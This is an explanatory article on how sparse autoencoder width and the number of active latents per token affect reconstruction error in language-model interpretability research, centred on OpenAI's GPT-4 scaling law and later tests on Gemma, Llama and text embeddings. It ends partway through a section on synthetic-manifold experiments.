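# Joint scaling of sparse autoencoder width and active latents per token

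## What dictionary width and active latents per token mean

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token (768 in GPT-2 small), called an activation. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs hoping that each direction will stand for one thing a person could name.

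Training an SAE requires choosing two numbers. The width, n, is the number of directions in the dictionary. The number of active latents, k, is how many of those directions the SAE uses to reconstruct the activation on a given token.

### Activations as sparse sums of directions

Individual neurons in a network often have no single clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

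The linear representation hypothesis offers a different unit. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present:

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here x is the activation, each f_i is the direction of one feature (a concept the model represents), and a_i is the strength of that feature on this token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", where the sum might contain directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Thousands of other features would have a strength of zero.

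According to the superposition hypothesis, a model also stores more features than its activations have dimensions. A d-dimensional space has only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap, and reading along one of them picks up a little of the others. Storing features this way works as long as few are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features share one dimension, one in the positive direction and one in the negative, and each is independently on with probability p. Reading a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second fails only when both are on and cancel out, which happens with probability p². This method captures a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 0.01 but only 57% when p is 0.3.

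Neither hypothesis is settled. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues treat linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Some models also seem to represent days and months on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, which a single direction cannot capture. Shi and colleagues note, however, that correlated one-dimensional features could also produce a circle. These doubts matter because an SAE returns a decomposition whether or not its assumptions hold.

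### The autoencoder

If both hypotheses are roughly right, finding the features is a problem of sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers studied long before language models. Both the directions and the weights are unknown, and there are more weights than there are numbers in the activation. The problem is solvable only because the weights are sparse. Classical methods search for the best weights separately for every input, which is too slow for billions of activations. An SAE replaces the search with one linear map followed by a simple nonlinear rule. Bricken and colleagues also preferred the SAE, though it is a weaker method, because a powerful solver might find features that the model itself cannot access.

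In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use at OpenAI, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each of the n entries of the vector z is a latent. The matrix W_dec has one column per latent, called the latent's decoder direction. The two b terms are learned offsets. The activation rule σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the average squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small over a very large number of tokens.

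Early papers use "feature" both for the latent and for the concept it is supposed to match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distinguish the two, which is important because it is disputed whether latents match features. The researcher chooses the number of latents, n, so a dictionary of 30 million latents is not evidence that the model has 30 million features.

A small example shows the parts working together. Take activations with three dimensions and an SAE with six latents, whose decoder directions point both ways along each axis. Let the encoder simply measure how far the activation extends along each direction, with no offsets. For the activation x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.3), and a rule that keeps only the two largest values, the latents are:

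| Latent | Decoder direction | Value before the rule | Value after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1) | −0.3 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2.0 times the first direction to 1.0 times the fourth and gets x̂ = (2.0, −1.0, 0). Only the third coordinate is off, so the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09.

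A raw error like 0.09 is hard to interpret without a scale. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. The resulting normalised MSE is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than the mean. If the mean in the example is the zero vector, the baseline error on this token is 4 + 1 + 0.09 = 5.09, and the normalised error is about 0.018. With only one active latent, it would be about 0.21.

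Real SAEs are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, which is a normalised MSE of at most 0.35.

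The nominal width can overstate how many latents are in use, because some stop firing during training and never recover. Researchers usually count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire over 10 million tokens. By that test, Templeton and colleagues had about 2% dead latents in the smallest of their three SAEs, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so only about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million latents were in use. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they did nothing to prevent it. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With these changes, 7% of the latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million. Without some such fix, the results of an experiment that varies n partly reflect how many latents die.

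### How the number of active latents is set

The first SAEs for language models used a plain ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The L1 term is the sum of the latent values, and λ sets its weight. The aim is to reduce L0, the number of nonzero latents, but L0 changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so L1 is used instead. L1 penalises the size of each latent as well as its presence, so it also lowers the values of latents that stay active, an effect called shrinkage. In the six-latent example, the penalised optimum lowers every active value by λ/2. Reducing latent 5 from 0.3 to zero takes λ = 0.6, which also lowers latent 1 from 2.0 to 1.7 and latent 4 from 1.0 to 0.7. The squared error is then 0.27, three times the error of keeping latents 1 and 4 at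 full size.

The other drawback is that λ does not determine L0. In Anthropic's research notes *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), SAEs of width 131,072 trained with λ = 5 had about 39 active latents on the feed-forward layer of a one-layer model and about 70 on a feed-forward layer of a four-layer model. L0 also changes with width and training length. In some cases, halving the number of latents and doubling the training changed MSE and L1 by at most 1% but reduced L0 by 30%.

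TopK drops the penalty and trains on squared error alone. It keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. The idea goes back to Makhzani and Frey in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to SAEs at the scale of GPT-4. Dropping the penalty removes the pressure to shrink activations, and the researcher can set L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. However, every token gets exactly k latents, no matter how much there is to describe. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal and would have preferred to constrain only the average number of active latents.

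BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), does that. For a batch of B tokens, it keeps the B × k largest latent values across the batch, so k is an average and a token can use more or fewer. Suppose the token above shares a batch with a second one, (0.2, 0.1, −1.4), and k is 2. TopK keeps two latents for each token, for a total squared error of 0.10. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which are 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.3. Three belong to the first token and one to the second, and the total error drops to 0.05. In a real SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found that the count ranged from one latent on some tokens to more than 80 on others. A cluster at the low end came from the beginning-of-text marker, which carries little information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch comparison, so a token's active latents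 no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

JumpReLU uses thresholds from the start. In the version that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, each latent has its own learned threshold θ. A value above θ passes through unchanged and anything below becomes zero:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

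The loss is the squared error plus λ times L0 itself. A small change in the threshold θ usually changes nothing on a given token, so the exact gradient with respect to θ is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate a gradient from the values close to the threshold. This method removes shrinkage, but the researcher still has to control L0 indirectly by adjusting λ. Bussmann and colleagues used λ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 to bring JumpReLU SAEs near 16, 32 and 64 active latents on GPT-2 small. The corresponding values on Gemma 2 2B were 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001.

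Reconstruction error depends heavily on L0. For one set of SAEs of constant width, trained on the activations passed between layers of a four-layer model, Anthropic reports a normalised MSE of 0.095 with 82 active latents, 0.163 with 33 and 0.255 with 9. If a wider SAE trained with an L1 penalty has a lower error than a narrow one, the gain may therefore come partly from the larger dictionary and partly from a change in L0. Anthropic's April 2024 scaling study tracked a single loss (squared error plus five times L1) against compute, so its results don't separate reconstruction from sparsity. To compare activation rules at exactly 128 active latents, Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between runs for every rule except TopK. With TopK, a researcher can train an SAE at any pair (n, k) and vary one while holding the other fixed, which allowed OpenAI to fit a joint scaling law in both.

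### The sparsity-reconstruction plot

The standard way to compare kinds of SAE is to plot reconstruction error against L0. Each trained SAE is a point, and the SAEs of one kind and width form a curve that falls as L0 rises. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that, for a given training method and dictionary size, it is typically impossible to make an SAE sparser without losing fidelity. The kind of SAE with the lowest curve is judged the best. Gao and colleagues used such a plot at a width of 32,768 to argue for TopK over ReLU, and Bussmann and colleagues used one at a width of 12,288 to argue for BatchTopK over TopK.

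A plot like this ranks curves but doesn't show which point along a curve is the right one. It rests on the assumption, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make explicit, that any sufficiently low L0 is as valid as any other. In practice, values of k from 32 to 150 are common, according to Barez and colleagues, and Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, cites a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 for most models. Joseph Bloom, replying to Burget, called the matter a possible area of debate and suggested that the "true L0" might be very high.

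Gao and colleagues observe in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct activations perfectly by having a latent close to every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. Low error and high sparsity are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found structure, at least in the limit of infinite width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and argue that a wrong L0 produces wrong latents at ordinary widths too.

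Researchers who vary n and k therefore have two separate questions to answer. The first is how the error falls as the dictionary grows and more latents are allowed to fire, and whether a formula can predict it. The second is whether an SAE with lower error also has better latents, meaning latents that each respond to a single feature of the model.

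## OpenAI's joint scaling law, fitted on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths, each at several values of k, on activations from GPT-4, then fitted a single formula to the reconstruction errors. In its announcement of this work, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, OpenAI wrote that a large language model represents a huge number of concepts, so an SAE may need to be "correspondingly huge" to come close to covering them. Very wide SAEs are expensive to train, and a formula fitted to narrower ones lets a researcher estimate the error before paying for the run.

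### The SAEs behind the fit

The activations come from GPT-4's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Gao and colleagues chose a point five sixths of the way through the network, late enough to contain many features but not so late that the layer specialises in predicting the next token. They cut the text into pieces of 64 tokens. They subtracted the average of each activation's entries from the activation, then scaled the result to length one. Without the scaling, tokens with long activations would weigh more in the squared error. For example, the first token's activation in GPT-2 small is more than ten times as long as the others in most layers.

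The plot of the joint fit shows five values of k, from 32 to 512, and widths on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 latents. Each combination of k and width needs its own training run, because changing k after training doesn't give the same result. When Gao and colleagues raised k in a trained TopK SAE, the error fell for values slightly above the original k, then rose substantially at higher values. They interpreted this as a kind of overfitting to the k used in training.

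### Why they trained to convergence

There are two natural ways to decide how long each SAE should train. One is to find the lowest error for a given amount of compute, as Anthropic had done two months earlier with its own loss. Gao and colleagues did this too, and fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

where C is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4. But they called the approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. People train a language model for its predictions, so a lower loss for the same money is simply better. They train an SAE for its latents, and the reconstruction is only a means of getting them.

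The paper also argues that comparing errors across widths is unfair, because a wider SAE has a looser information bottleneck. With k = 32, specifying which latents are active takes about 426 bits for an SAE with 131,072 latents and about 522 bits for one with 1,048,576. The wider SAE can therefore pass the decoder 96 more bits about each activation, even before counting the latents' values, so it could reach a lower error with latents that are no better.

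The other way is to train each SAE until its error stops improving, within some small tolerance. This gives a bound on the best reconstruction the training method can achieve at a given n and k. It also avoids cases where a wide SAE has a high error only because its training stopped too early. Converged errors still favour wide SAEs, so the objection about the bottleneck remains.

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) gives an idea of how large that problem can be. Koriagin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents on Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. Going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents raised explained variance (roughly one minus the normalised MSE) from 0.639 to 0.673 with 128 million training tokens, and from 0.653 to 0.720 with 1.28 billion. The gain was about half as large in the shorter runs. If OpenAI had stopped every run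 at the same early point, its width exponent would probably have come out too low.

Training an autoencoder to convergence takes a lot of compute. In one of OpenAI's sweeps, over widths from 2,048 to 65,536, runs took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on width and learning rate. For GPT-4, the number of tokens grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the width. An autoencoder eight times as wide therefore needs about 3.9 times as many tokens, and each token takes roughly eight times as much compute, so total compute rises by a factor of about 31. The largest learning rate at which training still converged also fell in proportion to 1/√n.

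Gao and colleagues point out that the trend in tokens can't continue forever. An average latent fires on a share k/n of tokens. If the token count grows more slowly than n, each latent gets fewer training examples as width increases, about half as many for every eightfold increase.

Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, never converged. By the 0.65 rule, it would have needed about 23 times as many tokens as an SAE with 131,072 latents, but they ran out of compute after 40 billion tokens. They plotted its best checkpoint alongside the consistent series of converged runs but did not include it in that series. An unfinished run can't be used to test a formula for converged error, so the evidence for the joint law comes from much narrower SAEs.

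### The formula

The fitted law for the normalised MSE is

$$L(n,k) = \exp\big(a + b_k \ln k + b_n \ln n + g \ln k \ln n\big) + \exp\big(z + e \ln k\big)$$

The first exponential is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is the floor, or irreducible loss, which depends on k but not on n. The six coefficients are:

| Coefficient | Value | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
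| a | −0.50 | The overall size of the reducible error |
| b_n | −0.017 | The effect of width when k is 1 |
| b_k | 0.26 | The part of the effect of k that doesn't depend on width |
| g | −0.042 | How much n and k strengthen each other's effect |
| z | −1.32 | The size of the floor when k is 1 |
| e | −0.085 | How fast the floor falls as k grows |

The formula is easier to read after collecting the terms that contain ln n. Since exp(c ln n) is the same as n to the power c, the law becomes

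$$L(n,k) = A(k)\, n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k), \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$$

with A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k) and B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k). Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write it this way. At any fixed k it is an ordinary power law in width plus a constant, and α(k) is the width exponent.

| k | Width exponent | Increase in width that halves the reducible error | Floor |
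|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | about 770 times | 0.22 |
| 32 | 0.16 | 71 times | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 46 times | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 23 times | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.28 | 12 times | 0.16 |

The row for k = 8 is an extrapolation, since the smallest k in the plotted fit is 32. Because g is negative, the table shows a bigger dictionary helping more when more latents can be active at once. A plausible reason is that when only a few latents can fire, those for larger parts of the activation will often displace a latent for a minor detail, so learning that latent does little to reduce the error.

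The interaction also means that increasing k helps more in wider SAEs. Collecting the terms in ln k shows that the reducible error falls as k to the power 0.042 ln n − 0.26. That exponent is about 0.15 at a width of 16,384, 0.23 at 131,072 and 0.32 at 1,048,576. Allowing more latents therefore improves the reconstruction at these widths, even though b_k is positive, because the interaction outweighs it. The two cancel at a width of about 490. For narrower SAEs the formula has the reducible error rising with k, which makes little sense, since an SAE can give any extra latents values close to zero. All the SAEs in the fit were much wider than that. The formula is an empirical summary of a grid of runs, and its shape doesn't come from a theory of what activations contain.

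The coefficients are also specific to one setting. When Gao and colleagues held k at 32 and trained SAEs on models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error and had worse exponents. At 128 active latents, error fell faster with width for TopK than for ReLU. OpenAI's announcement described the results as "smooth and predictable scaling", but the published coefficients have no error ranges. Gao and colleagues caution that some of their individual power-law fits are noisy, especially on GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates.

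### A worked example

Take an SAE with n = 131,072 and k = 32. The natural logarithms are 11.784 and 3.466, so the two parts of the error are

$$\exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \times 3.466 - 0.017 \times 11.784 - 0.042 \times 3.466 \times 11.784) \approx 0.220$$

$$\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \times 3.466) \approx 0.199$$

and the total is about 0.42. Repeating the calculation with eight times the width, four times the k, or both, gives:

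| n | k | Reducible error | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.36 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 128 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.28 |

The rows with a million latents go beyond the widths in the plotted fit, so they are predictions.

Here, increasing k lowers the error more than increasing width by the same factor. Starting from the first row, doubling k to 64 brings the total to about 0.37, and it takes a fourfold increase in width to do the same. But a larger k also makes each token's description longer, and the formula only predicts reconstruction error, not whether the latents at k = 64 are easier or harder to understand than those at k = 32.

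As the SAE grows, the floor's share of the error rises from a little under half in the first row to almost two thirds in the last. Doubling k lowers the floor by only about 6%, and halving the floor would take about 3,500 times as many active latents, far outside the range where the formula applies.

Exponents fitted with a floor can't be compared with exponents from work that omits it, even when the data are identical. Between the two widths in the example, at k = 32, the reducible error falls with an exponent of 0.16. A pure power law fitted to the total error over the same widths would give an exponent of about 0.08, because the constant floor flattens the curve.

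A falling error doesn't guarantee that the added latents represent new features either. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose some features are curves or surfaces in activation space, so that an SAE can keep lowering its error on one feature by covering it with more latents. Let the i-th most common feature have frequency proportional to i to the power −(1 + r), and let the error on a feature fall as m to the power −s when m latents cover it. If r is larger than s, total error is lowest when most latents cover the common features. The total error still follows a power law in the width n, with exponent s, but the number of features with at least one latent grows only as n to the power (1 + s)/(1 + r).

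If s = 0.16 (the GPT-4 exponent at k = 32) and r = 0.5, an SAE with eight times the width would cover about five times as many features. With a larger r, it would cover fewer. The value of r is only an illustration, and the calculation doesn't establish that GPT-4's features behave this way. But it shows that the smooth curve OpenAI found is compatible with an SAE that uses many of its new latents for concepts it already covered.

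### The floor

Gao and colleagues didn't expect their fits to need a constant term for irreducible error. Scaling laws for language models include one because text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model sometimes gets the next token wrong. An SAE's target is the same activation that it receives as input, so a large enough SAE could reconstruct every activation exactly. But the fits were substantially worse without the constant term, both for error against compute and for error at convergence. Alec Radford, a co-author of the paper, suggested adding it.

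OpenAI's hypothesized explanation is that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure. As an SAE gets wider, it captures highly structured components quickly and less structured ones more slowly. Some components may have no structure at all and behave like random noise.

To see how slowly an SAE learns noise, OpenAI's researchers trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The error scaled as width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on real activations from GPT-2 small. Halving the error therefore takes 14 times the width on real activations and about 34 million times on noise.

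A component that shrinks this slowly is hard to tell apart from a constant. If noise contributed 0.20 to the error at 10,000 latents, it would still contribute 0.18 at 100,000. A fit over that range could easily treat it as part of the constant floor, even though it would keep falling, to about 0.13 at a billion latents. So the test supports the idea that noise in GPT-4's activations could produce a bend like the one OpenAI saw. It isn't evidence that the noise is there, because the experiment used pure noise and measured nothing about GPT-4.

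Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such a component in the SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. They split each SAE's error into a part that a linear map could predict from the original activation and a remainder, the nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed L0, so the reduction in total error came from the linear part. When they trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the one trained on nonlinear error had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable latents. These results fit the idea that some of what an SAE misses is different in kind from the features it hasn't learned yet, but they don't settle what it is. It could be random noise, or it could arise because activations lie on curved surfaces that a few straight directions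 can't fit exactly, as Zaher and colleagues propose.

The size of the floor is also uncertain. OpenAI's fit of error against compute has a floor of 0.09, about half the value in the joint law. A different choice of k can't explain the gap, since the joint law still has a floor of 0.16 at k = 512. Both floors are extrapolated from SAEs well short of the limit, and a small change in a curve's shape can move its asymptote a lot. On Llama-3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 0.760 on explained variance at k = 32, which corresponds to a floor of about 0.24. That ceiling is also an extrapolation, since the best SAE in their main grid reached 0.720.

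Taken literally, the floor must be wrong. An infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 would have a latent for every possible activation and therefore zero error, but the formula gives 0.27. The same is true at larger k. Gao and colleagues note that, with their initialization, an infinitely wide TopK SAE would be optimal before any training.

The two claims don't conflict in practice, because reaching that limit takes an impractically large number of latents. By a standard estimate from coding theory, an SAE with k = 1 needs about 2³⁸⁴ times as many latents to halve its error on noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Real activations have more structure than noise, but an SAE that worked by memorising directions would still need an enormous dictionary. The floor is best understood as the level at which the curve appears to flatten over the widths OpenAI tried, not as a measurement of how much of GPT-4's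 activations an SAE can never capture.

### Where the formula stops

Gao and colleagues also state that the law holds only when k is small compared with d, the dimension of the activations. Once k reaches d, reconstruction becomes trivial, because a dictionary of just d independent directions can rebuild any vector in the space, even if those directions don't correspond to features. The true minimum error is then zero, but the formula doesn't include d, so its error floor declines only gradually as k passes d.

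The problem starts well before k equals d. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, many of the trends relating k to reconstruction error bend at around k = 512, and the error becomes much less sensitive to width. In a formula like the one fitted on GPT-4, the error instead becomes more sensitive to width as k grows, because the width exponent rises steadily. The change coincides with SAEs in which many latents fire on a large share of tokens, which begin to appear at around k = 256. Such an SAE behaves less like a sparse dictionary and more like principal component analysis, which describes data using the few directions that explain the most variance.

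OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's dimension, so we can't say exactly how close k = 512 comes to the limit. For GPT-2 small, the breakdown begins when k is between a third and two thirds of d.

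## Tests of the joint law on other models

OpenAI's coefficients describe one layer of GPT-4, but three parts of the formula could hold more widely: error that falls as a power of the width, a steeper fall at larger k, and a floor on the error. Other researchers have since looked for them in text embeddings, in every layer of two Gemma models, and in a single network that covers all the layers of Qwen3-8B. They found the power law in almost every case. There is less evidence on whether the fall steepens with k, and the fitted floors depend so much on the method that it's hard to say what they measure.

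### Embeddings of scientific papers

A text embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole text. In August 2024, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of paper abstracts, 272,000 from astronomy and 153,000 from computer science. The embeddings came from an OpenAI model and had 1,536 dimensions. For each field, they trained an SAE at every combination of four values of k and five widths from 3,072 to 12,288. They then fitted a power law in width at each k, with no floor:

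| k | Exponent, astronomy | Exponent, computer science | GPT-4 formula, same widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

These fits have no floor, so the last column gives the slope of GPT-4's total error between 3,072 and 12,288 latents rather than the width exponent α(k). Those widths are somewhat below the ones OpenAI fitted.

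For the computer science SAEs, the exponent rises by 0.05 between k = 16 and k = 128. The GPT-4 formula gives almost the same increase, which is good evidence that the interaction between n and k isn't specific to GPT-4. The astronomy exponent also rises up to k = 64 but then falls. At k = 128, the astronomy SAE with 6,144 latents has a higher error (0.1048) than the one with 4,608 (0.1033), so at least one of those runs probably went badly. With five widths spanning a factor of four, a single poor run can move an exponent by a few hundredths. The exponents are approximate even without an obvious outlier. For example, a straight-line fit to the published computer science errors at k = 32 gives 0.16 instead of 0.14.

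The errors are much lower than on GPT-4. With 12,288 latents and k = 32, the error is about 0.15 in both fields, while the GPT-4 formula gives 0.52. It is even below GPT-4's floor of 0.20 at that k, so the size of the floor can't be a general property of SAEs. Abstracts from one field are presumably much easier to describe than arbitrary text. The SAEs also saw each abstract about 50 times in astronomy and 88 times in computer science, and these are training errors, so some of the low error could reflect a close fit to those particular abstracts.

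O'Neill and colleagues also had GPT-4o label each latent using the abstracts that activated it most. GPT-4o-mini then used the label to predict which of six other abstracts would activate the latent. The median correlation between prediction and outcome ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 in astronomy and from 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science. It was higher for smaller n and k, probably because those SAEs learn coarser concepts that are easier to label. The SAEs with the lowest error in this grid therefore did not have the most predictable latents.

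A range of widths this narrow can't show whether the error has a floor. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a fit that includes one, for TopK SAEs with roughly 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. The fit has extra terms for g, the number of latents kept when a dictionary is truncated. In a complete dictionary g equals n, and collecting the terms gives a width exponent of 0.08 ln k − 0.27. This is about 0.06 at k = 64 and 0.12 at k = 128, so error again falls faster with width as k increases. But the exponent is close to zero at k = 32, and below k = 29 the formula predicts that reducible error rises with width. Rounding in the published coefficients could shift these exponents by as much as 0.05. The fit's R² of 0.978 isn't much reassurance, because it also covers truncated dictionaries, and truncation probably accounts for much of the variation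 in error.

### Every layer of two Gemma models

In May 2026, Zaher and colleagues published the largest test so far, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, which Google released for its Gemma 2 models. The SAEs cover all 26 layers of the 2B model and all 42 layers of the 9B model. They are JumpReLU SAEs, so their L0 values are scattered, and Zaher and colleagues interpolated between them to estimate the error at common values of k. When they left out one SAE at a time and predicted its error from the others, the median R² was above 0.99.

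The main obstacle was that most layers have SAEs of only two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model and 16,000 and 128,000 in the 9B model. At a given k, a power law with a floor has three unknowns, and two points can't determine them. Suppose the error is 0.40 at 16,384 latents and 0.34 at 65,536. A power law with an exponent of 0.12 and no floor passes through both points, and so does one with an exponent of 0.26 and a floor of 0.20. At a million latents, the first predicts an error of 0.25 and the second 0.27. Choosing between them would require an SAE of a third width.

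Zaher and colleagues therefore set the floor to zero and fitted only the four coefficients of the reducible error at each layer. At k = 50, the width exponent is high in the first layers, falls to a minimum in the middle of the network, and rises to a peak about five sixths of the way through, the relative depth at which OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAEs. The exponent there is about 0.15, compared with 0.181 for GPT-4.

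The GPT-4 and Gemma exponents match only because they come from different kinds of fit. The GPT-4 fit includes a floor and the Gemma fit does not, which gives Gemma a lower exponent. Fitting GPT-4's total error without a floor gives an exponent of only about 0.10 between 16,384 and 131,072 latents. Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at three layers of the 2B model, where the exponents at k = 50 were between 0.38 and 0.40, about twice GPT-4's exponent with a floor. Gemma's error therefore falls faster than GPT-4's on either measure.

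The law also fails outright in the first two layers of the 9B model, where the wider SAEs had a higher error than the narrower ones at k = 50, possibly because of insufficient training. Google trained the SAEs with 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. If 4 billion tokens were just enough for 16,000 latents, then under OpenAI's rule for GPT-4 (tokens growing as n^0.65), the SAEs would need about 10 billion at 65,000 latents, 15 billion at 128,000 and 60 billion at a million. The wide SAEs were trained on fewer tokens than this, which probably lowered the fitted exponents, especially for the 9B model. Too little training at the largest widths also flattens the curve, which can produce a spurious floor in the fit.

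### What the floor could be

Six layers, three in each model, have SAEs at enough widths to fit the full formula. Before fitting it, Zaher and colleagues removed points that no power law with a floor could produce, such as those where error rose with width or the slope became steeper. They kept 193 of 212 points, and most of those they removed came from the two largest widths. This filter is reasonable for estimating the floor, but data that pass it will tend to look like a power law with a floor, so the good fit is only weak evidence for the formula.

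They also tried three other shapes, including one with a second power law in place of the constant. A standard score that penalises extra parameters favoured the constant at five of the six layers. This result doesn't rule out OpenAI's suggestion of slowly learned noise, which would look almost constant over these widths.

A higher fitted floor can offset a larger fitted exponent, so comparing exponents between models can mislead. Koriagin and colleagues fitted Llama-3.1 8B at k = 32 and found a width exponent of 0.49, about three times the 0.16 in the GPT-4 formula. Their formula has a separate term for limited training data, so the two exponents aren't exactly comparable. Between about 16,000 and 128,000 latents, total error falls at similar rates in the two models, with an exponent of about 0.10 on Llama and 0.09 on GPT-4. The fits differ much more in how they divide that error between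 a floor and a part that shrinks with width.

Zaher and colleagues think the floor comes from the shape of the activations. They picture a layer's activations as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, inside the much larger activation space, and describe it mainly by its intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which one can move while staying on the surface, and curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a flat approximation. A few active latents can combine into any point of a small flat region, but if the surface bends out of that region, the reconstruction error grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance.

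In Gemma, curvature was the best single predictor of the exponents fitted without a floor, accounting for 98% of their variation across layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Depth could confound this result, since both curvature and the exponent change smoothly from layer to layer. To test this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the rest. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The best curve based on depth alone explained 18% in the 9B model and did worse than a constant in the 2B model. However, once they had subtracted a flexible function of depth, geometry couldn't predict what remained, so they haven't fully separated the effects of geometry and depth.

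Curvature seems to affect scaling mainly by raising the floor. In the three 2B layers, the exponent fitted without a floor falls from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rises, while the exponent fitted with a floor barely changes. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension also have higher floors. With only three layers per model, both rankings would match by chance about one time in 36.

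Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in which they could vary the two separately. Each was a flat patch of 4 to 16 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, bent by a sum of cosine waves. The height of the waves set the curvature and was zero in 13 manifolds. Zaher and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on each manifold with k = 32 and widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule throughout.

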